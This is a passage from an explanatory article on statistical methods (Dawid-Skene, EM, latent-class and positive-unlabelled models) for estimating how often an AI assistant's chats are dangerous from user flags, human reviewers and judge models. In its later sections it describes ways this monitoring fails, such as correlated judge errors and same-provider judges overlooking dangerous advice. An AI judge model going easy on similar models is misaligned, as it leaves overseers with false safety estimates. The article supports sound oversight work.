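If the company had to give every chat one label, the model would hardly improve on majority voting here. The two methods differ only in the fourth row, where the model's probability of danger is almost exactly 50%, and either would mislabel about 38 chats in 1,000. The model's probabilities are more useful than its labels. Majority voting labels the 46 chats that only A thought dangerous as safe, although nearly 10 of them are dangerous. A company that can review some chats again would want to include those 46.

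When raters differ more in accuracy, the model can overturn a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example with two labels, the first of which applies to 20% of items. Two weak raters choose the first label for an item and a stronger rater chooses the second. The weak raters wrongly give the first label to 40% and 30% of the items that belong to the second, so their votes for the first label are weak evidence. The probability that the majority is right is only 11%.

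The calculation is a weighted vote. Liu and Wang (2019) write it on a logarithmic scale in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, where each label's score is the log of its prevalence plus one term per rater. Majority voting instead adds one for each vote. The weight depends on both the rater and the answer they gave. A reviewer who calls nine chats in ten dangerous, whatever is in them, gets a likelihood ratio of 1 and so has no effect on the result. An overcautious reviewer who calls many harmless chats dangerous but misses almost no dangerous ones is still useful, because an answer of "harmless" from that reviewer is strong evidence.

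Many projects check their raters by measuring how often they agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels, and the example supports this. Reviewers A and B are right about 94% and 88% of the time, but because dangerous chats are so uncommon, their chance-corrected agreement is only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two raters who were always wrong would score 1, because they would always agree with each other.

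### Finding the error rates

So far we have assumed that the company knows the raters' error rates. In practice it sees only their votes. The problem looks circular because the company needs either the true labels or the error rates to work out the other.

Any guess at the prevalence and error rates implies a probability for the votes on each chat. Write π for the prevalence:

P(votes) = π × P(A's vote | dangerous) × P(B's vote | dangerous) × P(C's vote | dangerous) + (1 − π) × P(A's vote | harmless) × P(B's vote | harmless) × P(C's vote | harmless)

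Multiplying these probabilities over all the chats gives the *likelihood* of the guess, and the best estimates are the values that make it largest. Finding them directly is usually intractable, so Dawid and Skene used the *EM algorithm*, which alternates between two steps:

- **Expectation.** Take the current guesses at the prevalence and error rates as correct, and use Bayes' rule to compute each chat's probability of danger, as in the table above.
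- **Maximisation.** Take those probabilities as correct, and recompute the prevalence and error rates. A chat with an 85% probability of danger counts as 0.85 of a dangerous chat and 0.15 of a harmless one.

A reviewer's new sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities of danger for the chats the reviewer called dangerous, divided by the same sum for all the chats the reviewer labelled. The false-flag rate is the same ratio, calculated with each chat's probability of being harmless. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

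The 1,000 chats in the example can show this at work. A natural starting point is to take the majority verdict as the truth, which makes 95 chats dangerous. A called 78 of them dangerous, so A's first estimated sensitivity is 78/95, or 82%. B and C do too well at this stage, because each reviewer's own vote helped to decide the majority. Further rounds correct most of the error:

| Estimated sensitivity | Majority taken as truth | After one round of EM | When the numbers settle | True value |
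|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 81% | 76% | 71% | 70% |
| C | 73% | 66% | 61% | 60% |

The remaining gap comes from rounding the counts to whole chats. Real votes would add chance variation, and with only about 100 dangerous chats, each sensitivity estimate could be off by several percentage points.

EM can settle on a set of values that no small change improves, even though a better set exists elsewhere, so Dawid and Skene's abstract slightly overstates the algorithm's reliability in calling it "slow but sure". *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), therefore stresses the choice of starting point. The standard version also has to go through all the data in every round, which is awkward when flags keep arriving. Zhu, Xu and Yan (2015), in *Online Crowdsourcing*, adapted it to take one item at a time. Their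 version computes the new item's probabilities from the current error rates, then moves those rates slightly towards the rates implied by that item, with smaller moves as data accumulate.

Some methods get the error rates, or a good starting point for EM, more directly. *Spectral* methods extend the agreement calculation above to many raters at once. They build a table of how similarly the raters voted on each pair of items, then estimate the labels from its main direction of variation (its top eigenvector). *Tensor* methods tabulate the joint answers of three raters at a time, then split each three-way table into one component per true label. Three-way tables need a lot of data. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) showed that tables of two raters' answers are enough if, for each label, some rater recognises it well and seldom gives it to other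 items.

### Do the votes determine the answer?

A model is *identifiable* if knowing exactly how often each pattern of votes occurs would determine all its unknowns. Otherwise, several different answers fit the votes equally well, and more data won't help choose between them.

A useful first check on whether the error rates can be estimated is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of frequencies that are free to vary. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes and no, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so seven are free to vary. The unknowns are the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and false-flag rate, which also makes seven. Two raters produce only three free frequencies for five unknowns. Four raters produce fifteen for nine unknowns, and the extra six can be used to test the model's assumptions.

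The method can fail even when the count is right. If one of three raters is guessing, that rater agrees with the others only by chance, so the other two can be usefully compared only with each other. Ibrahim and colleagues' survey therefore requires at least three raters who have labelled enough of the same items and whose answers depend on the truth.

A company with only two reviewers may still be able to estimate their error rates. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two tests are enough if both are applied to two groups with different prevalences, and if each test has the same error rates in both groups. Each group supplies three free frequencies, and the resulting six match the number of unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences).

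Hui and Walter's example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, given to 555 people in a school district in the American South and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. From the test results alone, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

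The agreement is impressive, but the culture-proven patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group, so the check wasn't fully independent. Hui and Walter say it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is much less reasonable for two skin tests on the arm.

For flagged chats, the two groups could be chats where the user described a specific danger and chats that only got a thumbs-down, since the first group should contain a higher share of dangerous chats. Each reviewer must also have the same error rates in both groups, which is hard to ensure. A reviewer who has just read a frightening complaint may be more likely to see danger in the transcript, so the company would have to hide the complaints from reviewers. Even then, error rates might differ between the groups, because the dangers that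 users managed to describe are probably more obvious than the rest.

### Truth-tellers and liars

However many raters there are, their votes can't determine which of two opposite sets of accuracies is correct. In the agreement calculation, rater 1's squared skill was 0.64, so the skill itself could be 0.8 or −0.8. The votes fit equally well whether the three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time or 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

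The Dawid-Skene model has the same mirror image. If we swap the two labels in the example with reviewers A, B and C, 90% of the chats are dangerous, and the reviewers flag 5%, 10% and 10% of those but 80%, 70% and 60% of the harmless ones. This description is absurd, yet it predicts exactly the same frequency for each of the eight vote patterns. The model can divide the chats into two kinds in a way that explains the votes, but the votes don't establish which kind is dangerous.

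Choosing between the two solutions requires an outside assumption. Hui and Walter assume that the established test is better than chance. In the one-coin model, it is enough to know that one particular rater is right more than half the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the Dawid-Skene model to yes-or-no verdicts from judge models, picks the solution that agrees better with majority votes. A few *anchor cases*, whose true labels the company already knows, can also identify the right solution while relying less on the raters being mostly correct.

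A single liar among honest raters does little harm once the model has estimated that rater's error rates, since someone who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as someone who always gives the right one. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method fails when too many raters lie. If the company then assumes that most raters are honest, it will choose the wrong mirror-image solution, and its probabilities will be just as close to 0 or 1 as if it had chosen the right one.

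### Raters with only a few labels

The example assumed that every reviewer labels every chat, but in real projects many reviewers label only a small share of the items. In *Phrase Detectives*, an online game where players label features of text, half of the 294 players in one dataset had labelled 13 items or fewer, while one had labelled 3,395. The shortage of data is worse for rare dangers, because a rater's sensitivity can be estimated only from the dangerous chats they have seen. A rater who has seen two and caught both would get an estimated sensitivity of 100%.

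*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compares six models on that dataset and three others. Some *pool* the raters, which means they assume everyone has the same error rates. The original Dawid-Skene model is unpooled and estimates each rater's error rates separately. A *hierarchical* model falls between the two. It treats raters as members of one population, estimates how good they typically are and how much they vary, and uses both estimates as a shared starting assumption, or *prior*, about each rater.

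This pulls a rater's estimate towards the average, strongly when the rater has few labels and weakly when there are many. Suppose the average sensitivity is 70%, and the variation between raters makes the prior worth ten dangerous chats. The newcomer with two catches out of two then gets (7 + 2) / (10 + 2), or 75%. A veteran with 200 out of 200 gets 207/210, or about 99%. A hierarchical model also estimates from the data how many chats the prior is worth, so if raters are very alike, newcomers' estimates start close to the average and stay there longer.

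Paun and colleagues found that models that distinguish between raters generally did better than those that don't. They also found that unpooled models, which estimate each rater's error rates separately, can overfit, so a rater who was lucky on a handful of labels may appear skilled. A shared prior, which pulls each rater's estimate towards what is typical of the group, seems the sensible default for a company with many occasional raters. However, it makes a dishonest newcomer look about as reliable as a typical rater until evidence accumulates.

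### Does it beat majority voting?

Usually it does, by a margin that varies a lot. Ibrahim and colleagues' survey compares methods on three sets of yes-or-no labels from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. The figures are shares of items that each method labelled wrongly:

| Dataset | Items | Workers | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene with EM | Best of 10 model-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
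| TREC (document search) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| Bluebird (images of birds) | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% | 7.1% |

The largest gain was on Bluebird, with 13 errors instead of 23, a difference of only ten images. On TREC, nearly a third of the labels stayed wrong under every method, since no way of combining votes can supply information the voters didn't have. The 1979 algorithm came within a percentage point of the best method on the two larger datasets and took about three seconds on the largest.

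Some newer methods did worse than a simple majority vote. One spectral method got 49% of the items in the RTE dataset wrong, about the same as random guessing. It requires every rater to label every item, which crowd workers don't do. A company whose reviewers each see a small share of the flagged chats should avoid methods with this requirement.

When dangers are rare, a method can achieve a low overall error rate by calling nearly everything harmless, so overall error rates aren't the best guide. The survey reports a more relevant result from a biomedical text-labelling task with 120 raters, where switching from majority voting to Dawid-Skene raised the share of true cases found from 45% to 57% but lowered precision from 89% to 81%. A company looking for dangerous behaviour would probably welcome that trade-off, since an expert can reject a false positive but will never see a case the method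 discarded.

### Judge models as raters

Judge models are cheap enough to label every flagged chat several times, but they also make errors. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 of them on 5,000 prompts and responses, and found that their ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. Running the same judge repeatedly reduces only the variation between runs. A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It cites another in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge did.

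So a company would want to know which judges to trust, and the Dawid-Skene model can estimate that from their votes. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tried it on a panel of five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, rating news summaries, chat replies and translations. The table gives the correlation between the combined scores and human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking:

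| Benchmark | Items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat (chat replies) | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 (translations) | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

Dawid-Skene beats the plain average on all three benchmarks when there are plenty of items, but with 50 items it loses most of its lead and falls slightly behind on translations. When Ahn drew 30 other panels of five judges at random, Dawid-Skene with 50 items was on average worse than the plain average on every benchmark.

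This happens because each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells on a five-point scale, and 50 items leave most of them nearly empty. AGORA, Ahn's alternative, places every item on one continuous scale of quality and describes each judge with five numbers: four thresholds that show how the judge uses the rating scale, and one that measures how closely the judge's scores follow quality. A prior pulls that last number towards zero for uninformative judges. When Ahn added judges that answered at random, AGORA's accuracy held steady while the other two methods became less accurate.

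AGORA should lose much of its advantage on a yes-or-no question about danger, because a two-label confusion matrix has only two free numbers per judge and AGORA would also need two. The advantage would matter more if a company asked its judges to grade severity from 1 to 5. Either way, these benchmarks measure the quality of ordinary text, where good and bad items are both common.

Ahn also suggests measuring how unevenly the judges agree with one another, a check that needs no human labels. Across 60 random panels, AGORA tended to gain more over the plain average when agreement was more uneven, with correlations of 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on chat replies. If all the judges agree with each other about equally, the company may as well average them.

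Equal agreement can also mean that the judges share the same faults. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), at least 96.9% of each judge's wrong scores on an essay-scoring benchmark were too low. Extra judges would mostly have repeated the mistake, and a latent-class model would have counted their agreement as evidence that they were right.

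## When do latent-class estimates go wrong?

Judges who share a fault violate conditional independence, one of the assumptions that let a latent-class model work without an answer key. The model also needs enough dangerous chats to learn from and a hidden class that corresponds to danger, and whether a vote is missing must not depend on what it would have been. If any of these assumptions fails, the algorithm usually still produces plausible error rates, so a company can't rely on the output to reveal the problem.

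### Too few dangerous chats

Suppose the company in the running example draws 10,000 conversations at random and has three reviewers label each one. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the sample contains 0.1 dangerous conversations on average, so about 90% of samples this size contain none. No method can use a sample with no dangerous conversations to estimate how often reviewers recognise them. The company would need labels for all 10 million of a day's conversations to expect 100 dangerous ones.

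The model will still produce an answer, because it fits whatever division of the chats best explains the reviewers' agreement. Say 2% of chats contain crude jokes about violence, and each reviewer independently calls 40% of those dangerous, along with 1% of everything else. The model would find a class with a prevalence of about 2%, a sensitivity of 40% and a false-flag rate of 1%. It would fit the votes very well, but the class would consist of crude jokes and be 2,000 times as common as the danger the company wanted to measure.

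Research on rare classes mostly deals with classes much more common than rare dangerous AI behaviour. *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators* (2020) warns that rare classes are harder to define or justify statistically, but the smallest class in its simulations made up 3% of the population. In *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on real crowdsourced labels. In the most lopsided dataset, one label was 19 times as common as the other.

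Majority voting and Dawid-Skene can both miss most rare items. In three datasets where the most common of several labels was about ten times as frequent as the rarest, majority voting found an average of 18.5% of the rarest items and Dawid-Skene found 29.6%. These percentages are very rough because the datasets appear to be versions of one collection with only nine such items. Singer and colleagues propose a model that gives each rater a separate skill for each true label and each item its own difficulty. On yes-or-no datasets where one label was at least three times as common as the other, their model found 89% of the rarer items, compared with 80% for Dawid-Skene, but it also produced more false positives. On a product-classification task, it raised the share of rare items found from 64% to 82.5%, but a score that also penalises false positives fell from 0.84 to 0.71.

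The usual remedy for rarity is an *enriched sample*, in which the company includes more of the chats that are likely to be dangerous. The 1,000 filtered chats labelled by reviewers A, B and C were one such sample. The reviewers' error rates on it apply only to similar chats. Users had flagged all 100 of its dangerous chats, so these were probably more obvious than the dangerous chats nobody flagged, and a reviewer who catches 80% of them may catch a far smaller share of the others.

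An *informative prior*, meaning one strong enough to influence the result, can also stop the model from producing absurd estimates. But if the company assumes that reviewers' sensitivity is around 70%, and the sample contains no dangerous chats, the estimate will stay around 70% whatever their true sensitivity is.

### A hidden class that isn't danger

Even with plenty of dangerous chats, the model may divide them from the rest in the wrong place. Medical researchers can sometimes check for this by comparing a model's estimates with a reliable reference test. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, reports such a comparison for three hearing tests given to 666 people:

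| Hearing test | False positives, model's estimate | False positives, reference test | Missed cases, model's estimate | Missed cases, reference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model made every test look much better than it was. Spencer explains this with a result Uebersax published in 1988. Fitting a latent-class model in effect defines the classes so that the raters appear as accurate as possible. If the raters identify the model's class better than chance, and their votes don't also depend on the truth once that class is fixed, their error rates against the class can't be higher than their error rates against the truth.

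In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade there. The model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those who had, but according to the university's records, it missed 26.2%. Graduates who had forgotten or concealed a bad grade presumably did so each time they were asked, so the model seems to have grouped graduates by whether they admitted to a bad grade rather than whether they had received one.

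Reviewers of AI chats could similarly agree on which ones are offensive or annoying. Enrichment might make this worse if the filter favours chats with offensive language. Pepe and Janes (2007) were the first to analyse the hearing data this way. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, they conclude that such estimates need a clear clinical definition of the disease. A company needs an equally clear written definition of the danger, and it might ask reviewers separately whether a chat is offensive.

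Another option is to fit three classes, such as dangerous, merely offensive and ordinary, but this takes more than four raters. *Partially-Latent Class Models (pLCM) for Case-Control Studies of Childhood Pneumonia Etiology* (2014) points out that a three-class model with four raters is not identifiable, even though it has 14 unknowns and the votes give 15 free frequencies. An easier check is for an expert to read a few dozen chats from each class before anybody names the classes. The expert would soon notice if the "dangerous" class were full of crude jokes.

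### Flags that nobody sent

The reviewers in these examples answer yes or no about every chat they are given. Ordinary users only send positive flags, and they choose which conversations to flag. They don't report most of the dangerous chats, often because they noticed nothing, so recording every unflagged chat as a "harmless" vote would be a mistake.

The company can learn a little from a chat that isn't flagged if it already knows the users' sensitivity and false-flag rate, but it can't learn those rates from the flags. Each private chat has one user, so the company observes only the share of chats flagged, 0.1%, and can't estimate prevalence, sensitivity and the false-flag rate from that one number. The same 0.1% would result from the running example, with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a sensitivity of 2% and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, or from a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a sensitivity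 of 50% and a false-flag rate of 0.05%.

Comparing groups of users doesn't avoid the problem, since some groups report more readily than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) note in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that true and false reporting rates can't be estimated directly from reports, but show that an outside assumption can put a lower bound on a group's relative risk. Suppose a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and the company assumes that the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average. The group's risk of harm must then be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. This bound depends on the 1.25, which is a judgment.

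*Positive-unlabelled learning* is a family of methods for data in which some positive cases have a label and no other cases do, so the unlabelled set contains all the negative cases and the remaining positive ones (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023, *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*). The probability that a positive case gets a label is its *propensity score*, which *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) writes as e(x), where x is the case's features.

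These methods assume that negative cases never get a positive label. Raw flags violate this assumption badly, since 10,000 of the 10,002 daily flags in the running example are about harmless chats. The methods make sense only after experts have checked the flags and kept the two that are right.

The company then has to decide how the propensity varies. The simplest assumption is that every dangerous chat has the same chance of a flag. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) relaxes this by letting the chance depend on the recorded features of the case. The difference can be large. Suppose 20 of each day's 100 dangerous chats are obvious and users flag 8% of them, while the other 80 are subtle and users flag 0.5%. Over 100 days, this would give:

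| Kind of danger | Confirmed flags | Estimated total if every chat has a 2% chance of a flag | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 160 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Subtle | 40 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The single rate gives the right overall total but reverses which danger appears more common. Dividing each count by its own propensity would correct this, but the company doesn't know the propensities. If it guessed 1% for subtle dangers when the true figure was 0.5%, it would estimate 4,000 instead of 8,000.

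A company might try to use multiple-systems estimation, which estimates the number of unseen cases from the overlap between several sources, such as user reports, public posts and incident databases. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (2020) gives an example of two latent-class models that fit the same two lists perfectly but imply different numbers of cases missing from both. More data from the same two sources could not show which model is right.

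### Weighting for who labels what

Reviewers' votes can be selectively missing too. Some reviewers label many more chats than others, so they have more influence on the results. *Inverse-propensity weighting* compensates by dividing each vote by the estimated probability that the reviewer would label that chat. A vote from a reviewer who labels half of all chats gets a weight of 2, and a vote from one who labels 5% gets a weight of 20.

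Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested the idea on four public datasets. They estimated the probabilities from the pattern of who had labelled what, then added the weights to majority voting, Dawid-Skene and a third method that also models how hard each item is. To see what happens when labels are scarce, they kept a random two, five or eight labels per item. The table shows the share of items labelled correctly with two labels each, using the same middle setting for the weights throughout:

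| Dataset | Correlation between a worker's output and accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Weighted Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | −0.38 | 76.9% | 80.9% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| TEMP (order of events) | −0.38 | 78.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| WSD (meanings of words) | 0.06 | 97.3% | 97.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| SP (sentiment) | 0.10 | 88.2% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% |

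The gains are clearest in the first two datasets, where the busiest workers tended to be less accurate and some were apparently guessing. With eight labels per item, the gain on RTE shrinks to 1.2 percentage points for majority voting and 0.1 for Dawid-Skene. In simulations with known probabilities, weighting helped when busy workers were less accurate and did harm otherwise. A company can't tell which case applies without some true labels. If its busiest reviewers are also its most accurate, weighting will give them too little influence.

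Weighting can't repair users' flags. It gives more influence to the kinds of vote that the data under-represent, but an ordinary user's "harmless" vote is never recorded, so there are no such votes to weight.

The company can fill that gap by having experts review a random sample that includes unflagged chats. This shows fairly quickly what harmless chats look like and how often reviewers wrongly flag them. Finding the dangerous chats that reviewers missed takes much longer, because only 98 of the day's 9,989,998 unflagged chats are dangerous, or about one in 102,000. At two minutes per chat, an expert would need about 3,400 hours to find one. If experts read 10,000 chats and found no dangerous ones, they could only conclude that the prevalence was probably below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true figure.

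Sampling suspicious chats more heavily reduces the number that experts must review. Suppose a judge model gives high scores to 100,000 unflagged chats, including 80 of the 98 missed dangerous chats. Experts who sampled at random from that group would find one dangerous chat in every 1,250. As long as the company records each chat's chance of selection, it can weight the results to estimate the total. The other 18 dangerous chats would still be among almost 9.9 million low-scoring chats, and they would probably be the ones the judge model is worst at recognising.

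### Raters who make the same mistakes

When reviewers A and B called a chat dangerous and C called it harmless, the probability of danger was 85%, assuming that A and B judged independently. If B copies A instead, B's vote adds no information, so its probabilities are left out of the calculation. The two products become 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032 for a dangerous chat and 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405 for a harmless one. The probability of danger falls to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.0405), or about 44%.

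A company that had to estimate the error rates from the votes would do even worse. Because A and B always agree, the only two-class solution that fits is one in which both are perfect and the hidden class matches A's vote. The model would estimate the prevalence at 12.5% instead of 10% and C's sensitivity at 42% instead of 60%, and it would give this chat a 100% probability of danger. No test of fit could detect the error, because the model would fit the votes exactly.

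Most dependence is less extreme. Two reviewers may have had the same training, or a chat may be so subtle that everyone tends to miss it. A standard summary is the *effective number of raters*. If n raters are equally reliable and every pair's errors have a correlation of r, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by the effective number. That number falls from n when r = 0 to 1 when r = 1. As n grows, it approaches an upper limit of 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand raters are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

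Judge models seem to be close to such a ceiling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, using items that 100 people had already labelled. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39 and the effective number of judges was 2.2. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers to calibrate on. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the problem might be smaller on easier tasks.

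Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

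Using judges from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges on the general benchmark, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding more independent judges may not improve decisions if they are weaker and every vote counts equally.

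Shared mistakes are a particular worry when a company uses its own model to check its own assistant. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. A judge could overlook dangerous advice for the same reason.

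### Finding dependence and correcting for it

Results from medical statistics suggest that dependence is hard to detect from the votes alone. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few diagnostic tests, models that assume different kinds of dependence may fit the data about equally well. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) found that standard tests of fit often miss serious violations of a model's assumptions at the sample sizes medical studies typically use.

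A check for dependent tests can pick out the wrong pair. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests under 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. Tests 1 and 2 shared errors among people with the disease, and tests 3 and 4 were independent. A common diagnostic plot identified the right pair in 12% of datasets and picked tests 3 and 4 in 65%. As in the copying example, this is probably because the model shifts its hidden class towards the two tests that agree too often, which leaves the genuine agreement between the other two unexplained. The model also overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests, typically by about 9 percentage points and sometimes by nearly 40.

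One remedy is to add dependence terms to the model, either for particular pairs of raters or through a hidden trait of each case, such as its severity, that affects several raters at once. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) recommends this even when dependence is uncertain, because the more general model lost very little precision in the paper's simulations. But those simulations used five tests and a disease that half the population had. With three raters, the basic model has as many parameters as the data have free frequencies, so there is no room for an extra term. Four raters leave room for six extra terms, but allowing every pair to share errors in both classes would take twelve.

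A company can include all the terms anyway and use priors that pull the unnecessary ones towards zero. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that this worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only among the diseased or only among the healthy. With more complex dependence, the calculations often failed to converge. Models with the correct terms did much better than those that assumed independence, so it helps to find out beforehand which reviewers share training, instructions or an underlying AI model.

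Estimates that use anchor cases depend less on such guesses. The anchors' known labels are fixed, which keeps the hidden class from shifting to match raters who agree. If A and B labelled 50 anchors known to be dangerous, both would miss the same ten or so, which would reveal A's true sensitivity and the copying. Albert and Dodd examined the general approach in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). According to the summary of their work in NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

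When a danger is rare, having experts check a small percentage of a random sample isn't enough. If they checked 5% of 10,000 random chats, they would almost certainly end up with 500 harmless anchors and no dangerous ones. Checking 5% of the 1,000 enriched chats would yield only about five dangerous anchors. Even with 50 dangerous anchors, a reviewer who caught 35 of them could plausibly have a sensitivity anywhere between 57% and 83%.

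The company could create more anchors by writing dangerous chats itself or provoking the model into producing them. It is easy to make many of these, but they may be more blatant than real cases, and a reviewer who recognises a test may take more care than usual. Confirmed real cases avoid both problems, but nearly all of them come from dangers that somebody noticed. The experts who label them can also be wrong, and if they learned to recognise danger from the same guidelines as the reviewers, the anchors will contain the same mistakes that the reviewers make.

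## How can a reporter's track record be used?

When an expert checks a flag, the company learns how reliable the sender was as well as whether the chat was dangerous. The statistics are simpler than in a latent-class model because the company doesn't have to infer the truth from agreement among raters. The main difficulty is that most people send too few flags for the company to learn much about their reliability.

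### Counting upheld flags

Suppose 5% of the flags submitted through a form are correct. At the prevalence in the running example, that accuracy requires a likelihood ratio of about 5,300, so the form must ask about a specific danger.

Before experts have checked anything from a new reporter, the company's best guess at that person's precision is also 5%. A *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), represents both the guess and how confident the company is in it. It is a curve whose height at each possible precision p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the narrower the curve. Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 1/20, or 5%, and carries as much weight as 20 checked flags.

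If each flag is right with probability p, the probability that experts uphold s flags and reject f is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the height of the Beta(a, b) curve at p. The exponents add, giving Beta(a + s, b + f), so each upheld flag adds 1 to the first number and each rejected flag adds 1 to the second. Statisticians call this the *Beta-Bernoulli* update.

| Flags checked | Upheld | Distribution | Estimated precision | 95% range |
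|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 0.1% to 18% |
| 5 | 4 | Beta(5, 20) | 20% | 7% to 37% |
| 25 | 20 | Beta(21, 24) | 47% | 32% to 61% |
| 250 | 200 | Beta(201, 69) | 74% | 69% to 80% |

Experts upheld 80% of the flags in every row after the first, but the estimate approaches 80% only slowly. The prior's weight, here 20 flags, determines the speed. The company can estimate the right weight from people with long records, much as a hierarchical model does for raters.

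The update also assumes that experts check a random selection of each person's flags. If they read only the convincing ones, someone who sends 95 silly flags and 5 excellent ones will get a perfect record. (Detective, an algorithm for choosing which flagged news stories experts should check, has to balance learning about reporters against catching harmful stories quickly.)

### Why precision isn't skill

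Two reporters might each flag half of the dangerous chats they see and 1 in 10,000 of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5,000. One does office work with the model, and 1 in 100,000 of her chats is dangerous. The other works at a crisis service, where 1 in 1,000 of his chats is dangerous. About 5% of the office worker's flags will be right, compared with 83% of the crisis worker's. If the company then makes dangerous chats at the crisis service a tenth as common, the crisis worker's precision will fall to 33%, although he is as good at spotting danger as before.

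Calculating a likelihood ratio from precision requires knowing the prevalence. Published figures gave the prevalence for Snapchat's categories of content, but the same calculation for a single reporter would require the prevalence in that person's own conversations, which the company seldom knows.

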